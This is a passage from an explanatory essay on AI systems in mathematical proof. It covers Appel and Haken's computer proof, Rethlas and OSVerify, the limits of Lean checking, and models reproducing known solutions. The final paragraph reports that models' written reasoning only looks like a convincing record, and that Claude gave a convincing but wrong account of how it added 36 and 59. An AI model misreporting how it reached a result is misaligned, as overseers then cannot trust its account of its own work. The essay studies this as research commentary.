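Liu compares these systems with older computer proofs. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. A human argument had reduced the problem to a finite number of cases, which a computer worked through using a fixed program, without suggesting anything new. In the later systems, a learned model chooses what to try, which Liu calls "a form of intuition" that makes otherwise impossible searches feasible. Liu also thinks that systems such as AlphaEvolve still partly resemble brute force, because they search a narrow space that people defined beforehand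 and a program checks every candidate.

Some of the newest systems have no mechanical checker. Liu and collaborators built Rethlas, in which one AI agent writes a proof in ordinary mathematical English and another looks for errors. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. Another of their systems, OSVerify, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI manuscripts. Liu selected these cases, so we can't infer from them how often the systems help, but they show that a checker isn't necessarily simple. A language model's ability to notice a gap in an argument needs explaining as much as the ability to write the argument.

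### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks only the steps of a proof, so it would accept the same file from a person, from Claude or from random dice rolls that happened to produce it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces this to David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. The definition doesn't require anyone to understand the sequence. Nesterov adds that people can train a network to beat a chess grandmaster without being able to read the chess insight in its matrices.

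A model that produces a correct proof may have seen it before. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Liu reports that one of them had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof to copy, and even the programmers of Block's machine couldn't have stored one until somebody found it. Claude may still have relied heavily on known results, as mathematicians do. The file also doesn't show how much Alpöge contributed. He says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

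The text that a model writes while it works isn't a reliable record either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes this text as looking like a convincing paper trail, although researchers can remove much of it without harm. Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59 was similarly convincing but wrong. To find out how a model arrived at a step in a proof, researchers would have to trace and alter its internal activity, as Lindsey and colleagues did for "Austin". However, that method often gave little insight even for prompts far shorter than a proof.
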